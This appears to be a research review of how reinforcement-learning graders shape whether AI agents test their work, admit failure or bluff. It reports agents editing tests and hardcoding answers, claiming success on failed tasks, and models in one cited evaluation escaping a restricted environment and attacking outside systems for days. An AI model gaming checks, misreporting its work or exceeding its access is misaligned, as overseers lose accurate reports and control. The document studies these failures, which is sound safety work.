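In some training environments, the only grader is a program that runs tests or compares the answer with a key. An attempt that ends with "I could not do this" scores zero, like any other failure. Training reinforces attempts that score better than others at the same task, so it can never reinforce an admission that gets the lowest possible score. Any alternative with some chance of passing scores higher on average, including a guess or an attempt to fool the grader.

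*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes this point about language models that answer questions. It finds that four common benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer. On multiple-choice questions, guessing beats declining even for a model that knows nothing about the subject. The same applies to training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when any response without a matching number earns zero reward. Such a reward never trains the model to say that it doesn't know.

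This makes checking less valuable by removing one of its main uses, which is to find out that the work cannot be finished and say so. If x cannot exceed m, an agent gains from finding a fault only if it can repair the fault. The agent also does better by carrying on than by reporting that it cannot finish, since even a small chance of a pass is worth more than nothing.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to admissions of failure that earn no reward. They took small language models that already reported some of their failures and trained them on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding them only for solving the puzzles. Across 20 runs with one model, it ended up admitting anywhere from 26% to 90% of its failures, while the share of puzzles it solved varied only from 34% to 49%. The average admission rate fell slightly, from 68% to 63%, and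 half of the runs ended above the starting rate. In these experiments, the lack of a reward made the admission rate unpredictable but did not eliminate admissions.

The training pushed against admissions to some degree. An honest admission appears only in a failed attempt, and when a failed attempt scores below the others, the algorithm makes everything in it less likely, including the admission. This effect discouraged reporting failure in all 517 relevant groups of attempts. In separate experiments with code, rewarding admissions directly could restore them if the model still sometimes produced one, but not once it had stopped altogether, because the reward then had no admissions to strengthen.

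*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a LessWrong essay, argues that agents may be so persistent partly because they have no one to report to in training. If an environment has no simulated user, an agent is never rewarded for coming back to say it is stuck. Developers could add environments in which a requested file does not exist and the right response is to say so. But an agent can usually discover quickly that a file is missing. Unless other tasks turn out to be impossible only after a very long effort, the agent may learn to admit failure early but never after working for a long time. The author calls these ideas speculative and has no direct evidence of how companies simulate users in training.

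A July 2026 incident at OpenAI fits the argument. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, the company's models broke out of a restricted environment and compromised parts of its infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they spent more effort. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

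*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests persistence in coding agents by adding obstacles to solvable software tasks that only someone outside the environment can remove. The study marks the step where an agent has enough evidence to recognise this, then measures how much longer it continues and whether its final report fits the situation. It attributes the habit of continuing too long to training that optimises agents to finish the task.

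In one experiment, existing agents cheated less when they could report a problem. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with defective tests or checkers. With no added tool or policy, the agents cheated in 23.6% of runs, for example by writing expected answers directly into their code or editing the tests. A tool for reporting defects reduced this to 15.0%, and the tool plus a written policy against cheating reduced it to 5.3%.

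The agents could always have mentioned the defect in their submitted answer. Across all conditions, they did so in 213 of 1,800 runs, although they raised a concern in their visible reasoning or code comments in 797. Having a place to report is therefore not enough by itself. The tool came with instructions that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so Gomez cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the advice.

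*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the benchmark's larger tasks, which involve whole code repositories. Telling it to stop and report conflicting tests reduced this only to 54%, but letting it ask for human help reduced it to 9%. On simpler tasks, the instruction to stop and report reduced the rate from 92% to 1%.

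None of these changes retrained the models. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) did, by adding unanswerable mathematics problems to the training tasks. When these problems made up 10% of the mix, a small Qwen model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions in a separate test rose from 1% to 81%. Accuracy on answerable questions mostly fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. Training can therefore make a model admit more often that it cannot answer, if some of the tasks reward that admission.

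### What the model leaves out

The formula treats work as either sound or faulty, but many graders give partial credit. Mehta and colleagues used a reward equal to the fraction of requirements the work met, or zero if the agent broke something that had worked before. An agent that met 3 of 12 requirements earned 0.25, while one that met all 12 but broke one existing test earned zero.

With such a reward, the value of a check depends on the kind of fault it looks for. The figures here use the table's detection rate, repair rate and cost, and assume that the work has a fault half the time. If the fault is one missing requirement out of 12, the unrepaired work still earns 11/12 of the full reward, and the check is worth about −0.018. If the fault is a broken feature, the unrepaired work earns nothing, and the check is worth +0.12.

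Partial credit can also reward a failed attempt for useful behaviour along the way. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent's reward that includes a component for failed attempts, which would otherwise often score zero and provide little to learn from. If all faulty work earns such credit, whether or not the agent has found the fault, the agent gains less from repairing a fault and therefore less from checking for one. To encourage checking, the credit has to depend on what the agent discovers or discloses.

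Graders also make the opposite mistake and reject sound work. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites Epoch AI, a research group that found errors in about a third of the official solutions to its FrontierMath problems, and OpenAI, which found that 18.8% of the tasks it audited in a coding benchmark had tests for features the task description did not mention. If sound work earns only 0.8 on average, a repair also earns less, and the value of a check under the grader that tests the final state falls from +0.105 to +0.075.

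The formula uses one miss rate for all faults, but the relevant rate is how often the grader would miss the faults that the agent's check can find. Suppose a grader misses 60% of faults overall but catches every fault that the agent's own tests would reveal. Suppose also that the agent repairs half of the faults it finds and gets no reward for the rest. A free check then increases the agent's expected reward, because without it the agent would get no reward for any of those faults. The formula would show a decrease, because it uses the overall miss rate.

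Agents can also check more than once. If each check has an independent 60% chance of finding a fault when there is one, every clean result makes it more likely that the work is sound, so the next check is worth less. Under the grader that tests the final state, the first check is worth +0.105. If each result is clean, the second check is worth +0.047, the third +0.007 and the fourth −0.014, so the agent does best to stop after three clean results.

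Real checks are often less independent than this, and repeated repairs bring their own risks. In the model of Wu and colleagues, a repair turns an invalid plan into a valid one with probability α and damages a valid plan with probability β. If the current plan is valid with probability b, another round of repair changes that probability by

(1 − b)α − bβ.

Repair therefore helps only while b is below α/(α + β). If α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 0.83. One round of repair then raises a plan's chance of being valid from 50% to 70%, but lowers it from 90% to 86%. Wu and colleagues also show that the share of plans a verifier accepts can keep rising while the share that are valid falls.

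If an agent cannot tell which grader a task uses, what it learns depends on the average reward across graders. Suppose some of its training tasks use the grader in the table that tests the final state and the rest use the one that reads the transcript. Checking on every task then raises the average reward only if more than about 53% of the tasks use the final-state grader. An agent that can recognise the grader could get a higher reward by checking only on those tasks.

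An agent could also guess wrong about what the grader checks. During the Hugging Face incident, agents read a public paper and code describing the evaluation and concluded that they needed to find the correct answer and show they had used the intended method. OpenAI's internal grader did not check the method. Many agents already had the correct answer, but they kept attacking Hugging Face's systems for days without improving their scores.

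## What reinforcement learning does with that payoff

Average rewards define the value of a check, but a training algorithm has only the scores of the attempts the model happens to make. What the agent learns therefore depends on those attempts as well as on the payoff.

### From rewards to an update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this kind of training. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to solve mathematics problems. The model attempts the same task several times (64 in that paper), and the grader scores every attempt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get that attempt's advantage. The original version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in attempts with a positive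 advantage and less likely to repeat those in attempts with a negative advantage.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task and runs a check in four of them. With the grader that reads the transcript in the earlier example, an attempt with a check earns 0.83 on average and one without earns 0.95. The group's average is 0.89, so the attempts with a check have an expected advantage of −0.06 and the others +0.06. More generally, if k of n attempts include a check and V is the value of the check, the expected advantages are

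(n − k)V/n with the check and −kV/n without it.

The sign of V decides which way the average update goes.

A single group does not reliably show that sign. If each attempt simply passes or fails, apart from the small deduction for checking, the measured difference between the two sets of four attempts has a standard error of about 0.2, which is larger than the true difference of 0.12. Over 64 such groups, the standard error falls to about 0.026, and the difference becomes clear. With the grader that reads only the report, the true difference is −0.015, so even 64 groups would give the wrong sign about one time in five. A small bias can still add up over many updates.

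With an outcome reward, GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (a small piece of generated text) in an attempt. A test that finds a real fault becomes less likely if the attempt later fails for another reason, and a pointless test becomes more likely if the attempt succeeds. These errors average out only over many attempts. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that scores each step of a solution and credits each token only with the scores that come after it.

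Tool outputs usually need to be treated separately in training because the model did not write them. *CriticSearch* (2025), a paper on agents that use a search engine, trains the model on its own reasoning, queries and answers but excludes the search results. If test results are excluded in the same way, training changes how often an agent runs tests and how it responds to the results.

### Behaviour that never appears

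If none of the eight attempts includes a check, the group contains no information about whether checking pays. *Honesty Is a Race* gives a formula for the strength of the push when a model chooses between two answers. Applied to checking, the expected push from one group is proportional to

(n − 1)h(1 − h)V,

where h is the chance that an attempt includes a check. The push is strongest when the agent checks half the time. If it checks in 1% of attempts, the push is about 25 times weaker, and only 8% of groups of eight contain a check at all. If it never checks, the push is zero, however valuable a check would be. This is also why rewarding admissions of failure could not bring them back in models that had stopped making them.

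The same factor preserves habits that an agent already follows every time. If the agent checks its work on every attempt, the algorithm has no unchecked attempts to reinforce, even if they would score higher.

The one way around this limit is through the model's parameters, which all tasks share. An update on one task can change behaviour on another, including behaviour the model never shows on that other task. In the experiments in *Honesty Is a Race*, this effect is large.

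### Paying for a claim nobody can verify

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov ask when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, the model reads a short Python function and its specification. It can answer that the function is correct, or it can say the function is buggy and give an input on which it fails as a counterexample. A checker runs the function and a reference solution on that input, and accepts the counterexample if the function crashes or gives a different result.

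An accepted counterexample receives a reward of r, and a rejected one receives nothing. The answer "correct" receives a reward of b on every program. Tests cannot prove that a program is correct, so any real grader will sometimes reward the answer "correct" when the program has a bug. Bottman and Oblomkov left out the tests that would expose the bugs so that each buggy program would represent one whose bug real tests would miss.

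On a buggy program, the answer "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. If the model's counterexamples succeed at rate p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. In any group that contains both, the average update favours the honest attempt if pr is greater than b and the bluff if it is less. The baseline prediction is therefore that honesty survives training when

pr/b > 1.

One of the models started with p = 0.735, and b was 0.3. The ratio is 0.95 when r is 0.388 and 1.25 when r is 0.51. Whether a free check increases the agent's reward depends on a comparison of the same form, between the agent's expected reward after finding a fault and the miss rate.

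Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven conditions. Two used code, each with a different model. Four used logic puzzles, in which the model must say whether a set of facts and rules implies a goal. To show that the goal does not follow, the model has to list everything that follows, and a checker can verify the list. Saying that the goal follows earns b even without a valid proof. The puzzles had two depths, and each depth was tested with an unmodified model and a "sharpened" copy, which had first been trained with rewards only for valid proofs and lists.

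The seventh condition used school mathematics problems and reversed the roles. Saying "I don't know" was the safe choice that always earned b, giving an answer was the risky choice, and collapse meant falsely claiming ignorance.

A run survived if the model still gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant test items at the end, and collapsed if it did so on at most 20%. The relevant items were buggy programs, puzzles whose goal does not follow, and the mathematics problems.

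| Condition | Success rate before training (p) | Highest pr/b at which every run collapsed | Lowest pr/b at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
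| Mathematics, "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Runs with a ratio below 1 could collapse quickly and almost completely. At a ratio of 0.80, a model that had been honest on 99% of the depth-2 puzzles was honest on 1% or 2% of them after 40 training steps. In the mathematics condition, a ratio of 0.78 led the model to answer "I don't know" to at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

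The threshold of 1 applies to the version of GRPO used in these runs, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing by it would lower the threshold for the depth-2 model to about 0.77, but they did not train any models that way.

### A checker and a lottery

Some runs survived just below the threshold, which the baseline does not explain. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to practice. The checker rewards only valid work, so the model gets better at producing it, and its success rate can rise until honesty earns more reward than dishonesty.

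To test this, they replaced the checker with a lottery. An honest verdict received a reward of r at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training, whether or not the supporting list was valid. The two rewards had the same expected payoff at the start, but the lottery gave no extra reward when the model's success rate improved.

Nine matched pairs of runs were below the threshold, all on logic puzzles. Of the nine runs with the checker, five survived, two ended between the limits and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed. As expected, the model's skill also improved in the four checker runs at a ratio of 0.95. The share of valid attempts reached 90% by the end, about 12 percentage points above the starting model's rate, and only about 1 point of this gain came from attempting easier puzzles.

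The "race" in the title is between this improvement and the spread of bluffing. At a ratio of 0.95, the depth-2 model had to raise its success rate from 77% to about 81% before bluffs replaced the attempts it could learn from. This happened in all four runs, but only after honesty had fallen to between 6% and 48%. At 0.93, two runs that differed only in the order of their training data looked alike for 30 steps, but after 100 steps one was 76% honest and the other 35%.

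According to a mathematical model of the race, fitted to other runs, a depth-2 run can go either way between roughly 0.92 and 0.95. Before the depth-3 runs at 0.92 finished, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. None of the three survived, although all of them stayed more honest than the lottery runs from step 60 on.

The order of rewards matters for the same reason. When trained at the payoffs that gave the original model a ratio of 0.92, the sharpened depth-3 model stayed at least 67% honest throughout and ended at 78% to 82% in three runs. At the same payoffs, the original model fell to between 4% and 15% before ending at 20% to 47%. A developer could therefore reward verified work generously at first and reduce the reward once the model has become good at it.

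### The pull from correct programs

Correct programs complicate the comparison. On a correct program, "correct" is the right answer and earns b, while "buggy" earns nothing because no valid counterexample exists. Training rightly pushes the model towards "correct" on these programs, but because the parameters are shared, the push carries over to buggy ones. Taking this into account, the condition for a training step to increase honesty becomes

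p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate with more weight on the programs where the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the pull from the correct programs. In the code experiments,

κ = s × W(correct)/W(buggy).

Each W is the sum of h(1 − h) over the programs of that kind, where h is now the chance that the model says "buggy". It measures how much the model's verdicts still vary. The coupling s is about 0 if training on correct programs has no effect on the model's verdicts on buggy ones, and about 1 if it affects both equally. For the Qwen model, s was 0.89 and the ratio of the two sums was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. In terms of the ordinary success rate, pr/b had to exceed about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step.

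As the model learns to judge correct programs correctly, those programs influence training less, and the threshold moves back towards 1. In runs with a ratio between 1 and 1 + κ, the rate of calling buggy programs buggy should therefore fall before it recovers. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model's rate fell from 66% to zero within 30 steps and had recovered to only 39% after 100. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from training, the rate didn't dip and was 92% after ten steps, but by step 30 the model was also calling every correct program buggy.

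Rewarding counterexamples too heavily did similar damage. The measured couplings implied that above a ratio of about 2.2, the effect of training on buggy programs would override the right verdict on correct ones. At a ratio of 2, the two code models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs after 100 steps, about as many as before training. A ratio of 3 taught them to report bugs that did not exist. They then recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs, while calling 93% and 87% of buggy programs buggy.

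### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that bluffs may have lost the ability to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. Bottman and Oblomkov tested for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the kind of puzzle from the model's internal activations. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning and then applied it unchanged to the trained models.

In the ten depth-2 models that had collapsed, the probe still ranked a random puzzle whose goal followed and a random one whose goal did not in the right order 92% to 99% of the time. The models therefore still represented the difference, even though they had stopped reporting it. But the activations had shifted, so with its original cut-off the probe misclassified most of the puzzles whose goal did not follow, much as the models' answers did.

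When asked, Greenblatt's agents often admitted straight away that they had not finished a task, which would fit a similar gap between the information a model has and what it reports. The probe showed that information remained available inside small models trained on logic puzzles, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not probe their code models. Their result does not establish that Greenblatt's agents had such a gap.

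### From bug verdicts to tests

The models in these experiments faced a different choice from an agent deciding whether to test its own work. They could not run anything, and they judged a program that someone else had written, giving the verdict before any counterexample. They could not act on a failed counterexample because the attempt was already over. They also could not fix the bug, and fixing bugs is the main way a check can raise an agent's reward.

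The payoffs differ too. Few graders give r, the direct reward for exposing a fault, when the fault is in the agent's own work. An agent that finds a bug in its own code and cannot fix it may earn nothing for saying so. In that case r = 0, and the baseline condition fails for any positive b. On the other hand, in the experiments, answering "correct" earned b on every buggy program, whereas a grader that runs even mediocre tests will reject some of them.

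The collapse is also a change in what the model reports, and concealing a known fault is different from not looking for one. To show how training affects checking, an experiment must let the agent choose between gathering more evidence and giving its answer.

### Agents that answer too early

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied that choice in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*. In one of their games, an agent has to find which of four cups hides a red cylinder. It lifts cup 1 and finds a green cylinder, then lifts cup 3 and finds nothing. The red cylinder is now equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. The agent can lift another cup to be sure, or guess and be right half the time.

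Under an outcome reward, an agent that correctly guesses cup 4 earns as much as one that lifts the cup first. In these experiments the guesser earned slightly more, because the reward was multiplied by 0.999 for each step.

Guessing is still the worse strategy on average. Suppose that, from this point, the agent guesses in four of eight attempts and is right in two of them. In the other four, it lifts a cup and then answers correctly. Ignoring the tiny discount, the average reward is 0.75, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong guess has −0.75. GRPO therefore reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a supported answer. But the average advantage of a guess is −0.25, so with enough groups like this one, the agent should learn to lift a cup before answering.

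The models had few mixed groups to learn from. On the tabletop games, which include the cups, the untrained models took only 0.1 to 0.8 evidence-gathering steps per attempt. If every attempt in a group guesses, the comparison is only between lucky and unlucky guesses. After 50 updates, 19% to 53% of GRPO groups gave no learning signal because every attempt failed, leaving nothing to distinguish them.

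Looking also earns less reward if the agent misreads what it finds. On the tabletop games, even after the study's most successful training, two of the three models answered correctly only 52% and 56% of the time when they had enough evidence to be sure.

Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters each, on seven games. They tested the models on new versions of those games, on visual puzzles in which the agent sees only a small window at a time, and on household tasks in a simulated kitchen. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and test type, training with GRPO and an outcome reward lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point. Training with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second trained model to estimate the expected reward, lowered it by 5.1 points.

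However, the outcome reward did not make early answering much more common. Before training, 76% to 87% of the models' answers came before the evidence was sufficient, compared with 73% to 89% after GRPO. The model that was best at reading its evidence improved on the tabletop games. On turns when it had too little evidence, it answered 45% of the time before training and 25% after. It had also looked more often than the others before training, so its groups were more likely to include attempts worth reinforcing.

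### Rewarding the agent for knowing when to stop

Overconfidence does not fully explain the early answers. In some runs, Sin and colleagues asked the models to list the answers that were still possible before each action. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model had listed several possible answers, the untrained models still committed to one 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. For example, a model could write that the cylinder was under cup 2 or cup 4 and then answer cup 4.

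To correct this through training, the study used information available to the simulator but not to the agent. The simulator had the rules of each game, so it could calculate the exact posterior, the probability of each answer given everything the agent had observed. A planning program used these probabilities to score the agent's next action. If the observations have narrowed the cylinder's location to cup 2 or cup 4, lifting either cup scores 0 and naming cup 4 scores −7.42, wherever the cylinder actually is. The algorithm samples several possible next turns from the same point and compares their scores, so a guess gets no extra credit for happening to be right.

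After this training, the models committed on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their stated belief was still open. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations, by 17.1 points on average. It rose even in the simulated kitchen, where the models had not trained and no exact posterior was available.

The gain came almost entirely from stopping later. Answers based on sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51% of attempts on the training games, from 0.4% to 12% on the visual puzzles and from 36% to 74% in the kitchen. With the same amount of evidence, the trained models were no more accurate than before. Their individual steps were no more informative, and their stated beliefs were not consistently better.

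Rewarding accurate beliefs did not have the same effect. When Sin and colleagues trained one model by scoring only its stated belief, its accuracy on the training games was 24.6%, against 24.5% without training, and it fell on the other two benchmarks. The test software also rejected each first answer and asked the agent to check whether it had enough evidence, but this did little in most cases. On the tabletop games, the untrained models gathered more evidence only 2% to 17% of the time and otherwise repeated their answer.

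The new reward also caused problems. It penalised early answers heavily but extra steps only slightly, and one model learned to delay by taking steps that revealed nothing, such as turning on the spot. Scoring useless steps more strictly raised that model's share of informative steps on the training games from 21% to 28%. Across the three models, attempts at the training games that ended without an answer rose from 7% to 19% under the new reward. A reward for caution can produce too much of it, as happened both here and with the code models that reported bugs in correct programs.

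The comparison with outcome rewards reflects more than the difference in reward. Models trained on the posterior also wrote down their beliefs, which by itself raised accuracy by 3.8 points on average. Some of their training attempts also included moves chosen by the planning program, which exposed them to situations they would rarely have reached on their own. This exposure matters because an agent that almost never looks cannot learn much about the value of looking from its own attempts.

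### Two different causes

The bluffing experiments are direct evidence that a reward can cause unsupported claims. The same starting model ended up honest or dishonest depending on the payoffs, and replacing the checker with a lottery of equal initial value was enough to change the outcome. The bluffing cannot be just a leftover from earlier training, because some of the models that collapsed into it had been almost completely honest before.

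The cause was different in the games. The models answered too early before reinforcement learning began, and the outcome reward mostly failed to correct this, even though gathering evidence would have earned more on average if the models had read it well. A finished agent that skips tests could have acquired the habit either way. Measuring how often it tests before and after reinforcement learning would help distinguish the two causes. If the rate falls, the payoff may be the cause, whereas a rate that is low throughout suggests that training had too few examples of useful tests to reinforce.

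It is uncertain how either result carries over to the largest agents. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters for at most 200 steps per run, and most of their upper and lower limits for the threshold rest on a single run. A more capable model should find valid counterexamples more often, which would make honesty the better strategy at a lower reward. But it would also train on many kinds of task at once, and nobody knows whether a habit of claiming success would spread between them as easily as the verdict "correct" spread between programs. Sin and colleagues could calculate the exact posterior only because their games had known rules and a limited set of answers, whereas a software project has no comparable list of possible faults.

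Neither study let an agent write something, choose whether to test it, fix any faults it found and then report. A direct experiment would train copies of one agent under graders that differ only in how often they miss faults and how they treat a failed test. It would count the tests each copy runs as training goes on.

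## What judges reward when they read an agent's transcript

Researchers can measure two of the quantities in such an experiment without training anything. They can measure the miss rate m, which is how often a judge passes faulty work that the agent confidently reports as done, and how far the score falls when the fault is visible, which sets x. The earlier example of a judge that reads the transcript assumed 0.9 for m and 0.2 for x. If real judges miss fewer faults, or deduct less for the ones they can see, checking might raise the agent's reward after all.

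*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark gives a failed attempt the same score whether the agent admits the failure or claims success. A judge that reads the agent's words can treat the two cases differently.

### Failures reported as success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents' attempts at tasks after a program had determined the real outcomes. Most came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Of 9,876 transcripts from eight families of models, 1,730 ended with the database in the wrong state.

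Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message. If the agent claimed to have completed an action, such as processing a refund, the attempt counted as a false success. If the agent said it couldn't do something or handed the customer to a person, the attempt counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, were ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A person who labelled 200 of the transcripts agreed with the automatic labels 91.5% of the time.

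False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated user could also see and change the state, which would make a false claim easier to expose. However, telecom was the only domain where the user had this access, and it had just 15 false successes, so Advani does not conclude that the access caused the difference. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its reasoning, the Qwen model tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

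The second set came from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so the labels do not depend on anyone's reading of a message. The agent wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed attempts with such an entry. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never wrote "fail". It also comes from old models, such as GPT-4o.

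### Telling false success from real success

Advani then gave 295 of the tau2-bench transcripts to five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and stated its confidence, which Advani converted into a failure score from 0 to 1.

The study uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well these scores separate false successes from true ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, a judge that guesses has 0.5, and a judge that tends to get the order backwards has less than 0.5.

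No judge scored above 0.65 under any prompt. Advani tried a plain question, a checklist, a turn-by-turn review, a version without the agent's final message and a version without any of the agent's words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, scoring 0.64 without the final message, compared with 0.58 with it. It scored 0.63 when told exactly which actions the benchmark expected. GPT-4o scored between 0.46 and 0.55 across all prompts.

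The transcripts did contain usable evidence. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When the classifier and the best judge could each flag 10% of transcripts, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%, barely more than random flagging would. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from Advani's labels, which were based on wording in the agents' final messages. But a version trained without those messages did almost as well as one trained only on them.

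An AUROC does not determine m, because a judge that passes everything and a judge that rejects everything both have an AUROC of 0.5. But a value near 0.5 implies that faulty work with a confident report scores about as well as sound work. That puts m close to 1 in the formula, where an agent has little to gain from checking its work.

Advani's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and a company training an agent today could use a much stronger one. Some evidence suggests that graders of this kind have affected real training. Tosato notes that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, though Tosato did not test whether such pressure causes overclaiming.

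### What admitting failure costs

Comparing false successes with honest failures gives more information about x. Both kinds of attempt failed, so a judge that scored only results would rate them alike. In Advani's tests on tau2-bench, the AUROC for this comparison was between 0.18 and 0.30 in all 25 combinations of judge and prompt, so the judge considered the honest failure worse in 70% to 82% of pairs. For three of the judges, Advani also compared transcripts by their wording, and the average failure score was 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed success.

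The judges correctly recognized the honestly reported failures as failures, but they wrongly believed the false claims. For training, though, only the difference in score matters. Suppose sound work and falsely reported work score the same, and work with an admitted fault receives 0.3 points less. An agent that repairs half of the faults it finds and admits the rest then loses an average of 0.15 points each time it finds one.

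Some of that gap must have another cause, because the two groups contain different attempts, often at different tasks. In AppWorld, the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, with none of its words and no final verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still tended to rate the honest failures as worse, with an AUROC of 0.27 to 0.37, while GPT-4o with its best prompt showed almost no preference. Agents that admit failure may leave a record that looks less complete, for example because they never attempted the refund. Some of the "honest failures" were also not admissions, since Advani counted messages that ended by asking the customer whether to proceed.

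A smaller test comes closer to isolating the effect of admitting failure. Advani took transcripts in which an agent had failed and said so, and had a model rewrite only the final message to claim success. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%). If those verdicts were the reward, admitting failure would have lowered it by about 0.24 on average. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the final message affects the verdict even when the judge can read the rest of the transcript.

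An agent can also disclose doubt about its work rather than a known failure. Several studies have measured how graders react to doubt, mostly in question answering. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which are models trained on preferences to score responses, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five preferred a plain wrong answer to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the correct answer carried the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

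Studies from 2024 had already found a bias against expressed uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human annotators also disliked hedging, although they did not favour emphatic certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence ratings to identical answers and found that reward models consistently scored an answer higher when its confidence rating was higher, whether or not the answer was good. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found a similar bias in language models prompted to act as judges, including GPT-4o.

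Developers can reduce this bias. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activations that corresponded to hedging and removed it. The reward models then still scored the plain answer higher on questions they had originally ranked correctly, but scored the hedged answer higher on questions they had ranked wrongly.

The effect of a penalty for doubt on checking is less clear. If an agent finds a fault it cannot fix and expresses doubt about the result, the penalty lowers x and discourages checking. But an agent that says it has not tested its work would also lose reward. Running a test that passes would remove the need for that disclaimer, so the same penalty could encourage checking. An agent that doesn't mention the missing test avoids the penalty without running one.

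### What the judge can see

Judges miss some faults because nothing they see reveals them. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues modelled people who rate an agent after seeing only part of what happened. They proved that, under some conditions, training on such ratings produces an agent that makes its work look better than it is, goes to unnecessary lengths to impress the raters, or does both. The second possibility complicates the argument that training discourages checking, because an agent might run unnecessary tests to impress a rater.

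Choosing a better judge does little to make up for missing evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three judges to find errors in text, with and without the source material the text was supposed to follow. Although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, all three had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

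In one example, an assistant retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the passages did not give a cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

Kumar and colleagues chose what each judge saw, but when a judge reads only the transcript, an agent can withhold evidence by skipping a test. A grader that gathers its own evidence depends less on the agent. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two graders on 120 completed attempts at computer tasks. A program that inspected the state of the applications agreed with human annotators on 113 of them, while a language-model judge agreed on 95. Many of the mistakes were hard to see on the screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells.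 In terminal tasks, the judge saw only a narrow window of the output and had to infer the rest.

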